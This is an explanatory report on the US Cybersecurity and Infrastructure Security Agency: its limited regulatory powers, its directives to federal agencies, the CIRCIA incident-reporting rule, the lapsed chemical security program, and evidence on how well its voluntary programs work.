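# CISA: a lead cybersecurity agency without regulatory power, and its exposure to politics

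## What is CISA, and why does the lead cyber agency not regulate?

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is the part of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that protects the computer networks of federal civilian agencies. It also helps other organizations protect their networks, including state and local governments and the companies that run the country's pipelines, power stations, hospitals and water systems. Congress created CISA in November 2018 by renaming and reorganizing an older DHS directorate.

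CISA is the lead agency in its field, which means that it coordinates the government's work on the problem, whether or not it can command the other bodies involved. Toward private companies it is, with narrow exceptions, a non-regulatory agency: it advises, warns and helps, but cannot set binding rules or impose fines. The Congressional Research Service, in *DHS's Cybersecurity Mission* (2023), put the split in a sentence. DHS can compel federal agencies to act, but it "must collaborate and entice" everyone else. (The Research Service is the nonpartisan research staff of Congress.)

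### Critical infrastructure and its owners

Since 2001, US law has defined critical infrastructure as systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that losing them would badly damage security, the economy, or public health and safety. This definition is broad, and officials have had trouble applying it. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that a DHS database of key assets grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, when it included petting zoos and water parks. A later, stricter list had 1,404 entries in 2021. In practice, the government divides critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, including energy, water, communications, health care, finance and dams.

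Private companies own or run much of this infrastructure. They have good commercial reasons to protect it, but those reasons cover only their own losses, and a failure often harms others too. In January 2019, on the coldest day of the year, an accidental fire at a small natural gas pumping station in rural Michigan threatened the whole gas distribution system. The governor had to ask residents to turn down their thermostats to keep the system from collapsing, and carmakers temporarily halted production. In May 2021 criminals deliberately caused a similar disruption, when a ransomware attack on the Colonial Pipeline Company led to a week-long shutdown of 5,500 miles of fuel pipeline on the East Coast.

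The basic case for government involvement is that a company deciding how much to spend on security has little reason to count the carmaker's lost production or the cold house. A 2011 study cited by the Congressional Research Service found that a company's own cost-benefit analysis mattered most to its spending on risk reduction. Many operators in the study also believed the government would, or should, cover the wider social costs of a terrorist attack on their facilities. This doesn't settle whether the government should order companies to spend more or persuade them to.

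### What the 2018 Act changed

Before 2018 the job belonged to the National Protection and Programs Directorate, a unit of DHS whose name did not indicate its cybersecurity role. The House first passed a bill to replace it with CISA in December 2017, the Senate passed an amended version the following October, and President Trump signed the law on 16 November 2018. Most of the law simply "redesignates" the directorate, as the White House (2018) announced.

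The *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Act of 2018* made the directorate an operational component of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), with a name that companies and foreign governments could recognize. Its under secretary became a director, who still reports to the Secretary of Homeland Security, and the incumbent could stay on in the new post. Congress also narrowed the agency's portfolio by moving the office that manages biometric identity records elsewhere in DHS and telling the secretary to find a suitable home for the Federal Protective Service, which guards federal buildings.

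Congress also explicitly limited the Act. Section 5 rules out any reading that would give the secretary new "programmatic, regulatory, or enforcement authorities" or reduce the powers of other agencies. Section 6 authorizes no additional money. A congressional report on the measure, which FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report* quoted at the time, gave the purpose as helping the agency carry out "existing authorities". Christopher Krebs, the first director, likewise told HSToday's readers that CISA "continues" the directorate's mission.

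The 2018 Act directs CISA's director to "lead" cybersecurity and infrastructure security programs, but only "for the Agency", and to "coordinate" with other departments and with companies. The director gives infrastructure owners analysis and technical help "upon request". These provisions do not require an operator that hasn't asked for help to let CISA inspect anything.

The main exception was a program CISA inherited, under which DHS set anti-terrorism security standards for chemical facilities and sent inspectors to enforce them. Congress let the program lapse in July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but an objection in the Senate blocked the bill. CISA's chemical inspectors continued to offer voluntary help to the plants they had regulated. Outside the chemical sector, Congress has given CISA modest powers since 2018. It granted the agency a limited right to subpoena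 internet providers in 2021 and told it to write a rule on incident reporting in 2022. CISA was still finalizing that rule in September 2026, according to *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026).

### Divisions, regions and size

The 2018 Act gave CISA three divisions. The Cybersecurity Division handles federal networks and the agency's other cyber work, the Infrastructure Security Division works to protect critical infrastructure, and the Emergency Communications Division helps police, fire and medical services stay in contact during a crisis. CISA then added three units. The National Risk Management Center analyzes risks that run across sectors, such as the dependence of hospitals on electricity. The Integrated Operations Division runs the agency's information hub and its link to the intelligence services. The Stakeholder Engagement Division manages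 relations with industry and other outside partners.

As a non-regulatory agency, CISA depends heavily on field staff to offer its services in person. Across ten regions, its cybersecurity advisors and protective security advisors visit operators and help them find weak points, and other specialists have worked with emergency services and election offices. Since 2021, Congress has also required the agency to keep a coordinator in every state. Under the U.S. Code's *Cybersecurity State Coordinator* section, these officials build relationships with private companies "on a voluntary basis". CISA's services are free to recipients and include vulnerability scanning, intrusion monitoring and physical security assessments. The agency also pays for the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalog, a public list of known software flaws.

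CISA was never a large organization for such a broad remit. Wikipedia's article *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency* lists 3,641 employees and an annual budget of $3.0 billion for 2025, figures that presumably predate most of that year's staff losses.

### What "lead" means beside other agencies

CISA's director is the National Coordinator for the security and resilience of critical infrastructure, a role President Biden confirmed in a 2024 memorandum. Each of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors also has a sector risk management agency, the federal department or agency responsible for it. The Department of Energy is responsible for energy, the Treasury for financial services, and the Environmental Protection Agency for water. The Department of Homeland Security leads eight sectors alone and shares two more, government facilities and transport, with other departments.

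The U.S. Code directs these sector agencies to provide expertise, assess risks, recommend security measures, share information and coordinate with independent regulators. This role does not itself give them regulatory power, so when a sector agency can compel a company, its power comes from another statute. Many have such statutes, and SC Media has pointed out that sector agencies "often hold the actual statutory authority" even as CISA and the FBI have become more prominent.

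CISA coordinates security for nuclear facilities as their sector agency, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission writes and enforces the rules, including those on protecting plants against deliberate attack. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), by contrast, works with pipeline companies as partners and can also give them orders. For years it had that power but preferred voluntary guidelines, and it did not track whether companies adopted them. It began issuing binding directives after the Colonial attack and has since issued more than twenty for pipelines and railways.

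The table below lists the main cases. It draws on the two Congressional Research Service reports already named and a third, *Cybersecurity* (2026), which compares the rules of several DHS agencies.

| Area | Who coordinates and advises | Who can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Federal civilian agencies | CISA | CISA, through binding directives |
| Pipelines and railways | TSA, with the Department of Transportation | TSA |
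| Ships and ports | Coast Guard | Coast Guard, under a cybersecurity rule in force since July 2025 |
| Electricity | Department of Energy | Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC); the Energy Secretary in a declared grid emergency |
| Nuclear plants | CISA | Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
| Banks and markets | Treasury | Financial regulators, including the Securities and Exchange Commission |
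| Hospitals | Department of Health and Human Services | The same department, under the health privacy law HIPAA |
| Chemical plants | CISA | CISA until July 2023; no successor to its anti-terrorism standards |

Agencies divide the work differently once an attack is under way. Under an Obama-era presidential directive, DHS leads "asset response", which means helping the victim recover, while the FBI leads "threat response", the criminal investigation. The military can help civilian agencies when necessary. The National Cyber Director in the White House coordinates policy across agencies but cannot make them adopt common rules.

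A company that has just lost control of its network may hear from CISA, the FBI, its sector agency and its regulator within a few days. CISA's job is to understand the overall situation, but it often has the least power to demand information from the company.

### Why Congress chose cooperation

The preference for voluntary cooperation is twenty years older than CISA. President Clinton's 1998 directive on critical infrastructure called for partnerships with industry and made market incentives "the first choice". The Congressional Research Service has described regulation under the directive as a last resort, for market failures that threatened Americans' health or safety. Later administrations kept this preference. The 2013 national infrastructure plan still held that government could encourage companies, through active partnership, to invest beyond their commercial interest.

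Industry's resistance to mandates partly explains why CISA does not regulate. The Cybersecurity Act of 2012 died in the Senate amid opposition from the US Chamber of Commerce, even though its sponsors had already made its mandatory security standards voluntary. Six years later the Chamber applauded the CISA Act, as HSToday reported. That law imposed no requirements on the Chamber's members, which likely explains its support.

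The companies' main complaint is cost. TSA's proposed rule for pipelines, railways and buses would cost about $2.14 billion over ten years and cover about 293 operators, or roughly $7 million each. Industry participants told the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, that some of them spend up to half their staff's time on cybersecurity compliance. That figure comes from people with an interest in fewer rules, but the rules as written do overlap. The Congressional Research Service found that the Coast Guard's rule and the proposed TSA and CISA rules define a reportable incident differently and set different deadlines, so a pipeline terminal in a port could have to satisfy all three. It also found that nobody knows how many facilities are in that position.

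A better argument, in principle, is that companies would share less information with a regulator. Most attacks on private infrastructure happen on networks that the government cannot see, so it relies on companies to report them. A company that reports an attack admits a weakness, and it will hesitate to do so if the official who takes the report can also fine it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development observed in 2019 that operators may hold back information when they fear that disclosure will lead to costs they must bear themselves. The Congressional Research Service counts the chance to talk to officials "in a nonregulatory setting" among the main reasons companies take part.

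Congress and DHS built much of the system around this worry. Under a 2002 law, vulnerability information that companies give DHS in good faith stays confidential. The 2015 information-sharing law shields companies from liability when they share cyber threat data. From 2006, the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council let officials and companies discuss sensitive matters without the open-meeting rules that normally bind federal advisory committees. DHS abolished the council in March 2025. *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure security framework* (Geller, 2026) reports a backlash from operators and experts. CISA set up a replacement, ANCHOR-CI, only in July 2026, according to *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026). The backlash suggests that companies value the protected setting and were not merely using it as an argument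 against rules.

Still, regulation may not drive out cooperation. The Congressional Research Service notes that oil and gas companies have been most active in voluntary partnerships in the heavily regulated segments, such as offshore drilling. The less regulated onshore segment seems to have produced nothing comparable. This is a single industry, and offshore drilling may differ in other ways that encourage companies to work together, but it is evidence against the idea that regulated companies stop talking to the government. Agencies that both regulate and advise usually separate the two roles, which is another way to protect cooperation.

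The variety of the sectors is a good reason not to make CISA the single regulator of everything. An attack on a ship's navigation system has little in common with one on a stock exchange, and a rule that suits both may be too vague to help either. A rule for every sector would also cover far more organizations. TSA's proposed rule would apply to a few hundred operators that the agency has selected by risk, while CISA's pending reporting rule, which spans all 16 sectors, would apply to about 316,000 entities. This variety does not justify leaving a sector without any regulator, however, and most developed countries combine voluntary schemes with mandates where a failure could be catastrophic, as with nuclear plants or gas pipelines.

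American policy moved somewhat in that direction after the Colonial attack. In a 2024 memorandum, Biden kept the sector agencies and their partnerships in place, but, as the Congressional Research Service (2024) reported, he also told agencies with regulatory powers to use them to set minimum requirements. The Trump administration has since moved the other way, promising in its March 2026 national cybersecurity strategy to align CISA's reporting rule "with industry preferences to reduce regulatory burden".

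## What can CISA order, and whom?

CISA's binding orders go mostly to other federal agencies. Its few powers over private companies are narrow. Even after its long-delayed reporting rule takes effect, CISA will not be able to dictate how a bank or phone company secures its network.

### Directives to federal agencies

A binding operational directive requires federal agencies to protect their information systems. Congress gave the Secretary of Homeland Security the power to issue these directives in 2014, and CISA exercises it on the secretary's behalf. They bind civilian agencies in the executive branch, but do not cover national security systems or certain systems run by the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. For everyone else, a directive is only advice. When CISA issued a new one in June 2026, Chris Butera, its acting head of cybersecurity, encouraged states and companies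 to follow it too, but said that "our authorities only extend to the federal civilian executive branch", according to AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*.

Since 2015 the secretary has also been able to issue emergency directives in response to a specific threat. In December 2020 investigators discovered that Russian hackers had hidden a back door in SolarWinds Orion, a widely used program for managing networks. CISA ordered civilian agencies to disconnect the affected versions immediately. Thousands of other organizations had installed the tainted update, but CISA could only urge them to do the same.

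The best-known binding directive, CISA's *BOD 22-01* of November 2021, deals with software flaws that attackers are already using. According to the directive, the government's database listed more than 160,000 known flaws, but attackers had used fewer than 4 percent of them. The usual severity scores were a poor guide to which flaws mattered, because they do not reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw. Some of the most damaging attacks had combined several flaws with middling scores. Of the flaws they exploited, attackers were using 42 percent on the day of disclosure, half within two days and 75 percent within 28 days.

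CISA therefore set up a public catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities. To be listed, a flaw needs an official identifier, reliable evidence that attackers have used it, and a clear fix, such as an update from the vendor. CISA committed to adding each flaw within 24 hours of receiving the evidence, which comes mainly from security companies, researchers and other governments. Once a flaw was listed, every civilian agency had two weeks to fix it if its identifier dated from 2021 or later, and six months if the identifier was older. CISA could change these deadlines if the risk was grave.

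If an agency could not apply the fix in time, it had to take the device off its network. CISA granted no waivers, though it offered to discuss hard cases. Agencies also had to make sure that contractors did the same for equipment they hosted on an agency's behalf. Agencies reported their progress, increasingly through an automated dashboard, and CISA sent a yearly status report to the secretary, the White House budget office and the National Cyber Director. CISA (2021) only "strongly recommends" that companies and state governments use the same catalog.

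Two weeks was a long time by CISA's own figures on how quickly attackers move. In June 2026 CISA issued a replacement, BOD 26-04, which revoked the 2021 directive and one from 2019 (Smith, 2026, *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*). Agencies now have three days to fix the most dangerous flaws, or else disable the equipment or disconnect it from the internet. *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise* (Satter, 2026) attributes the change partly to hackers' use of artificial intelligence.

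Four questions determine the deadline under BOD 26-04:

- Is the device exposed to the public internet?
- Is the flaw in CISA's catalog?
- Can attackers automate the attack?
- Would a successful attack give them total control of the device?

If at least three answers are yes, the agency has three days to fix the flaw. Other flaws have longer deadlines or can wait for the next system upgrade. CISA found that only 1 percent of agencies' flaws needed a fix within three days, while more than 60 percent could wait for an upgrade. The directive is stricter than its predecessor about a few flaws and more lenient about most. Federal News Network's *CISA gives agencies days to patch critical PHP bugs* (2026) reports that in late October hackers were exploiting critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, and agencies had until that Thursday to install the patches.

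### What happens to an agency that disobeys

Very little happens to an agency that misses a deadline. SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* noted that the 2021 directive carried no penalty. CISA cannot fine another agency, cut its budget or discipline its officials. The 2014 statute, reproduced in Justia's *2014 US Code*, gives the power "to enforce accountability" to the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. The director can use the budget process to pressure an agency. CISA can report the agency to OMB but cannot make OMB act.

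In another directive, issued in December 2024, CISA told agencies to adopt secure configurations for their cloud services by June 2025. The required settings included blocking outdated login methods and enforcing multifactor authentication, which asks users for a second proof of identity besides a password. In September 2026 the inspector general of DHS, the department's internal watchdog, reported that 88 of 102 agencies had not adopted all the mandatory settings, and that 78 were still not in compliance in February 2026, eight months after the deadline (Starks, 2026, *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders*). The inspector general concluded that CISA "lacks the authority necessary" to make agencies carry out its directives fully and on time.

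This count is strict, because an agency that adopted every mandatory setting but one would still fail. It doesn't show how much of the work agencies left undone. An earlier audit, the Government Accountability Office's *Information Technology* (2020), was more favorable. It concluded that the directives had often strengthened federal cybersecurity, though agencies did not always finish on time and DHS did not consistently check that they had complied.

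Giving CISA more power over agencies might not solve the problem either. OMB has the budget powers that CISA lacks, and agencies have been slow to follow its rules too. OMB told them to complete inventories of their networked devices by September 2024. GAO's *Internet of Things* (2026) found that two years later only seven of 22 large civilian agencies had met all of OMB's inventory requirements. The agencies blamed technical limits, a lack of resources and competing priorities. OMB had also failed to issue updated guidance, so it wasn't enforcing its requirements as strongly as it could have. Still, an agency without enough skilled staff will probably miss CISA's deadlines too, whatever the penalty.

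CISA's directives do affect some private companies through their government contracts. BOD 26-04 does not apply to contractors, but CISA told agencies to review their contracts with companies that support or operate federal systems (Wiley, *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, 2026). FedRAMP (2026), the program that approves cloud services for government use, aligned its rules on finding and fixing flaws with the directive. It gave cloud providers until 7 December 2026 to adopt these rules, which they must follow if they want federal customers. The directive places no requirements on a water company that has no federal contract.

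### The power to find out who owns a device

CISA scans the internet for vulnerable equipment and sometimes finds an industrial controller, a small computer that opens valves or runs pumps, whose owner it can't identify because it sees only an IP address. The internet provider knows which customer uses that address, but federal privacy law generally bars it from giving customer records to the government without a legal demand.

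Congress dealt with this problem in section 1716 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2021, which became law on 1 January 2021. The section lets CISA's director issue an administrative subpoena, a demand for information that does not need a judge's approval in advance. The director must first have found a specific vulnerability in a connected device, have reason to believe that it relates to critical infrastructure, and have been unable to identify the owner. Congress excluded personal computers, phones and home routers, and limited each subpoena to 20 devices and to basic customer details, such as a name and address.

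The subpoena binds the internet provider and places no new obligation on the device's owner. If the provider refuses to comply, CISA can ask the Attorney General to seek enforcement in federal court. Within seven days of identifying the owner, CISA must send them a warning and tell them that any response is voluntary. CISA must also tell Congress every year how many of these subpoenas it has issued, and publish a version of that report.

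Congress designed the subpoena power to remove one practical obstacle to voluntary help, which is that owners can't fix a vulnerability they never hear about. CISA can use a subpoena to make sure its warning reaches the owner, but an owner who then does nothing has broken no law that CISA enforces.

### The chemical program that Congress let lapse

The agency's one true regulatory program was the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, which applied to chemical plants. Congress authorized it in 2006 out of concern that terrorists might steal chemicals to make explosives or release a toxic cloud near a city, and DHS began running it in 2007.

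Any site that held more than a set quantity of any of about 300 listed chemicals had to report it. CISA then assessed the risk and placed the most dangerous sites, about 3,200 by 2023, in one of four tiers. Each of these sites had to assess its weaknesses and write a security plan that met 18 standards, including ones for perimeter security, theft, cybersecurity and employee background checks. CISA reviewed the plan and sent inspectors to check whether the site was following it.

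The standards set goals and let each company choose how to meet them. One plant might protect a storage tank with a fence and guards, another with cameras and alarms, and CISA could not reject a plan just because it lacked a particular measure. This flexibility partly answers the argument that no single set of rules can suit very different facilities. If a company failed to comply, CISA could order it to correct the problem, then impose civil fines, and as a last resort order it to stop operating. CISA has never had comparable powers over any other group of private companies.

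After the program's legal authority expired on 28 July 2023, companies no longer had to report their chemicals or follow their security plans. Inspectors could enter only by invitation, so CISA would not have learned of security gaps unless a company asked for help. By the agency's account, more than a third of its past inspections had found at least one gap. CISA also stopped checking employees and visitors against the government's terrorist watchlist, a service that had handled roughly 9,000 names a month.

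In its fiscal 2027 budget, the Trump administration proposed eliminating what was left of the program, including 223 positions, citing the lapse of its legal authority, according to Cybersecurity Dive. If Congress agrees, reviving the program would require a new law and a new staff of inspectors.

### CIRCIA: a duty to report attacks

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which President Biden signed in March 2022, will give CISA its broadest power over private companies. After the SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline attacks, Congress decided that voluntary reports gave officials too little information about what was happening on American networks.

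CIRCIA requires a covered organization to report a serious incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. Congress left CISA to decide which organizations and incidents to cover, and the requirements do not apply until CISA's final rule takes effect.

If CISA suspects that a company has failed to report, it first asks the company for information. If it gets no adequate answer within 72 hours, it can issue a subpoena. If the company ignores the subpoena, CISA can refer the matter to the Attorney General, who can sue, and a court can punish continued refusal as contempt. A federal contractor also risks losing government business. CISA itself cannot impose fines.

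Congress gave companies a reason to report on time. The government cannot use a company's report as evidence in an enforcement action against it, and the public cannot obtain the report under freedom-of-information law. A company that waits for a subpoena does not get this protection for its answer, as Frank Balonis, an executive at the security company Kiteworks, told Poireault (2026) in *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for Sweeping New Cyber Reporting Rules*. Even when a company reports on time, a regulator can still investigate the incident using other evidence.

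Another executive, Emil Sayegh of the compliance company CyberSheath, told Poireault that CIRCIA would make CISA "a meaningful enforcement authority". That is true only of reporting, because CIRCIA will not let CISA require a company to install a patch, replace a weak password or hire a security officer. Both executives work for companies that stand to gain when customers worry about new rules.

The rule CISA proposed in April 2024 would cover any organization in the 16 critical infrastructure sectors that exceeds the government's size limit for a small business. It would also cover some organizations of any size, including many hospitals, communications providers and defense contractors. About 72,000 of the roughly 316,000 covered entities are defense contractors and subcontractors, which already have to report incidents to the Pentagon.

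The proposal would require a report if an incident seriously harmed an organization's systems, threatened safety or disrupted its services, or if attackers got in through a supplier. The organization would then have to keep its logs, communications and other evidence for two years. CISA estimated the total cost at $2.6 billion over 11 years, of which industry would pay about $1.4 billion and the government the rest. Industry's share is an average of about $4,400 per covered entity, while TSA's proposed security rule would cost millions of dollars per operator. Reporting an attack is far cheaper than meeting a security standard, which may be one reason Congress was willing to require it. Costs would vary widely, though, because a company that never has a serious incident would pay little beyond the cost of reading the rule.

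Industry objected to the proposal mainly on these grounds:

- **Scope.** Many commenters wanted CISA to cover fewer organizations and fewer kinds of incident.
- **Burden.** Companies complained about the amount of detail in the reports, the record-keeping and the short deadlines, which fall while they are still fighting an attack.
- **Duplication.** The rule would overlap with those of other agencies, a particular worry for utilities, as Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* described.

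The complaint about duplication is the most persuasive, and Congress partly anticipated it. CIRCIA excuses a company from reporting to CISA if it already sends substantially similar information to another agency on a similar timetable, but only if the two agencies have agreed to share the reports. Congress also set up a council under DHS to make federal reporting rules more consistent. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said in September 2026 that "a lot of attention" had gone into making the final rule fit existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

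The argument for a rule that covers many companies is that reports are most useful in large numbers. A break-in that looks isolated in one company's report may prove to be part of a campaign once twenty companies have reported, which can give CISA time to warn the next target. A rule that covered only the largest companies would miss attacks that begin with smaller ones. This argument depends on CISA having enough analysts to read the reports and act on them quickly. If it doesn't, companies will bear the cost of reporting and get few warnings in return.

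CISA missed the legal deadline of October 2025 for finishing the rule, and then a target of May 2026. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) attributed part of the delay to a shutdown of DHS. CISA sent the rule to OMB for review on 1 October 2026. Neither agency had released the text, so companies could not tell how far CISA had met their objections. In *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, Wiley advised them to ask OMB for meetings quickly, because OMB often clears final rules within a few weeks.

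*CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that OMB was still reviewing the CIRCIA reporting rule on 10 November. More than four and a half years after Biden signed CIRCIA, only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA.

### An example: a hacked water utility

A private water company that serves 50,000 people might run its pumps with a controller that is open to the internet and still has the manufacturer's default password. In July 2026 attackers disrupted operations in the water sector by changing the passwords on controllers like this and disconnecting them.

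Suppose CISA finds the device during a scan before the CIRCIA rule takes effect. It can't tell who owns the device, so it subpoenas the internet provider, learns the company's name and warns the company. CISA recommends changing the password and taking the controller off the public internet, and offers a free security assessment. If the company ignores the message, CISA can write again or send its regional advisor, but it can't order the company to make the changes or threaten it with a fine.

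CISA might turn to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), but the EPA's own powers over water systems' cybersecurity are limited. Under a 2018 law, a water system that serves more than 3,300 people must assess its risks, including cyber risks, and certify to the EPA every five years that it has done so. In March 2023 the EPA told states to include cybersecurity in their regular inspections of water systems. It withdrew the instruction that October, after several states and water associations challenged it in court.

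Then attackers lock the company out of its controller. Staff run the pumps by hand for two days, and the company pays a ransom. The company does not have to tell CISA about either the attack or the payment. CISA may learn about them from the news or not at all, and other utilities with the same device may get no warning.

Suppose instead that the attack happens after the rule takes effect, and that the final rule matches the 2024 proposal. The company must report the attack because the proposal covers water systems that serve more than 3,300 people and the disruption is serious enough to count. It has 72 hours to report the attack and 24 hours to report the ransom. If it doesn't, and CISA hears about the attack another way, CISA can demand the facts, issue a subpoena and ask the Attorney General to go to court. With those facts, CISA can warn other utilities while the attackers are still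 active.

The company would still have broken no CISA rule by ignoring CISA's warning. Even after the attack, CISA could not order it to change the password on its other controllers.

If the utility belonged to a city, it would have the same duty to report, but CISA could not enforce that duty because Congress exempted state and local governments from the subpoena and the lawsuit. Most Americans get their water from publicly owned systems.

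## How well has voluntary cooperation worked?

CISA has little power to give companies orders, so it has to make cooperation easy. It provides free scans, warnings and advice, and it offers companies private access to officials who know what attackers are doing. The available evidence suggests that this works fairly well with companies that sign up and respond, and poorly with the rest. Most of the favorable figures come from CISA itself, and few measure attacks prevented.

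### Scanning, performance goals and the list of exploited flaws

Organizations that enroll in CISA's vulnerability scanning give the agency their internet addresses. CISA checks these from outside the organization's network for outdated software and exposed services, and sends a weekly report. About 7,800 critical infrastructure organizations had enrolled by August 2024. That equals only a few percent of the number of entities that CISA's proposed reporting rule would cover, though the two groups are not quite the same.

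The scans also supply most of the evidence on CISA's performance goals, a set of 37 basic security measures that the agency published in October 2022 and asks operators to adopt. CISA studied enrolled organizations over the two years to August 2024 and found progress on six of the goals, though it called the overall impact "moderate". Among flaws that attackers were known to be using, repair times and the number of open cases fell by 50 percent for critical flaws and 25 percent for high-severity flaws, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The average number of exploitable services per organization, such as remote desktop connections open to the internet, fell from 12 to about eight, according to Security Boulevard's *Critical Infrastructure Seeing Benefits of Government Program, CISA Says* (2025).

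Even this result may overstate the effect of CISA's help, because the study had no comparison group and can't separate that effect from improvements companies were making anyway. Organizations that volunteer for scanning probably care more about security than those that don't, and the group changed as new members joined. An outside scan also can't show whether a company trains its staff or keeps usable backups. Still, this is some of CISA's better evidence, because the agency measured real equipment instead of relying on companies' descriptions of themselves. CISA released a second version of the goals in December 2025.

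Companies can use CISA's public catalog of exploited flaws without enrolling, while federal agencies must follow it. Bitsight, a company that rates organizations' security from outside, studied the catalog's use in 2024. Organizations fixed listed flaws about three and a half times as fast as other flaws, but the median repair of a listed flaw still took nearly six months. Publicity presumably explains some of the difference, since a flaw that attackers are using gets attention whether or not CISA lists it. Federal agencies, which were required to meet CISA's deadlines, did so more often than other organizations.

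### Early warnings of ransomware

Ransomware gangs often need hours or days between breaking into a network and encrypting it. Security researchers and companies sometimes notice the break-in during that time and tip off CISA, whose staff contact the victim. DeGrazia, citing an event with CISA official Dave Stern, reports in *CISA's Pre-Ransomware Notification and You* that the agency had sent more than 4,300 of these warnings since late 2022, potentially preventing an estimated $9 billion in damage.

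That comes to about $2.1 million per warning. A serious ransomware attack can easily cost that much, but the total is right only if warnings saved that amount on average, including those that recipients ignored or didn't need. Unlike the number of warnings, the $9 billion is an estimate of what would have happened without CISA's work, and no auditor seems to have checked it.

A related program better shows how companies respond. In 2023 CISA sent 1,754 warnings to organizations with internet-facing devices that had flaws ransomware gangs commonly use, and then scanned the devices again. In 852 cases, or 49 percent, the owner had patched the device, protected it in some other way or taken it offline. Some would have done so without the warning. In the remaining cases, as far as CISA could see, the owner left the device exposed despite a specific, free warning.

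In a 2024 audit, GAO asked 13 selected outside organizations about CISA's help with operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. Twelve described positive experiences, though seven also described problems. CISA had only four employees and five contractors to respond to attacks on these systems, too few to handle serious attacks in several places at once. McKay (2026) reported in *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* that CISA has scaled back its help to operators since losing staff in 2025. The agency's October 2026 strategy includes a yearlong review of its services, according to *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

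### The Collaborative and the Secure by Design pledge

CISA also works with the companies that build and defend other companies' networks. It set up the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative in August 2021 with large technology, telecoms and security companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and Verizon. Members share what they see on their networks and plan responses with government agencies. A company like Microsoft can see attacks on thousands of customers, so a handful of members can tell CISA more than hundreds of individual operators could.

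An early test came that December, when researchers disclosed a severe flaw in Log4j, free software used in thousands of products. CISA used the Collaborative to pool what members were seeing, and published a running list of affected products. The following July, the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and executives convened by DHS, reported that it knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through the flaw. This is encouraging, but the Collaborative was only one part of a huge response, since CISA had also ordered federal agencies to fix the flaw and software companies had their own reasons to act quickly.

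Enthusiasm later faded. In 2024 several unnamed participants complained to Politico that the Collaborative was badly managed, slow to act on tips and short of technical experts. That June a committee of outside advisers to CISA also called for changes, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*. The anonymous complaints don't show how many members were unhappy, but the committee's call for changes makes them hard to dismiss. Nobody seems to have measured whether the Collaborative reduced the number or severity of attacks.

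The Secure by Design pledge, which CISA launched in May 2024, asks software makers to remove weaknesses before their customers have to deal with them. Signatories promised to try to show measurable progress within a year on seven goals, such as wider use of multifactor authentication and fewer default passwords. The pledge began with 68 companies and had more than 250 by early 2025.

The pledge succeeded in recruiting companies, but its effect on security is much harder to judge. It is not legally binding, and each company chooses how to measure and report its progress. A company that was already improving could sign with almost no extra effort. CISA aimed the pledge at business software and left physical devices out of its formal scope, so the maker of a pump controller with a factory password had no commitment to change that password.

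### What happened to automated threat sharing

Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service that CISA launched in 2016 under the information-sharing law of 2015, was supposed to make cooperation nearly effortless. If a bank's security system spots an internet address that is sending out malware, it can send that address to CISA in a machine-readable form. CISA then passes it to the other participants, whose systems can block it.

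The figures below come from *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a report by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general that uses CISA's data. Indicators here include recommended defenses as well as signs of an attack.

| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Indicators shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1.7 million |
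| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 million |

In a 2024 report, the inspector general found that threat sharing fell by 93 percent between 2020 and 2022. Most of the drop came from one federal agency, which the report did not name. The agency stopped contributing because of "unspecified security concerns" about moving data from its own system, according to FedScoop's *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*.

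The inspector general mainly blamed CISA's poor outreach for the loss of participants. CISA had no strategy for recruiting and keeping them, and in May 2022 it stopped promoting the service without explanation. One major organization learned of the service only through its own research. The inspector general repeatedly tried and failed to interview senior executives about an abandoned plan to advertise the service. CISA also couldn't say what the service had cost in 2021 and 2022.

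The timing doesn't fit this explanation very well. Participation fell by half between 2020 and 2021, before CISA paused its outreach, though the lack of a strategy may go back further. Participants may have stopped participating because they found the data unhelpful. An earlier audit, DHS OIG (2022), found that CISA had made "limited progress" on the quality of threat information in 2019 and 2020, even as membership grew.

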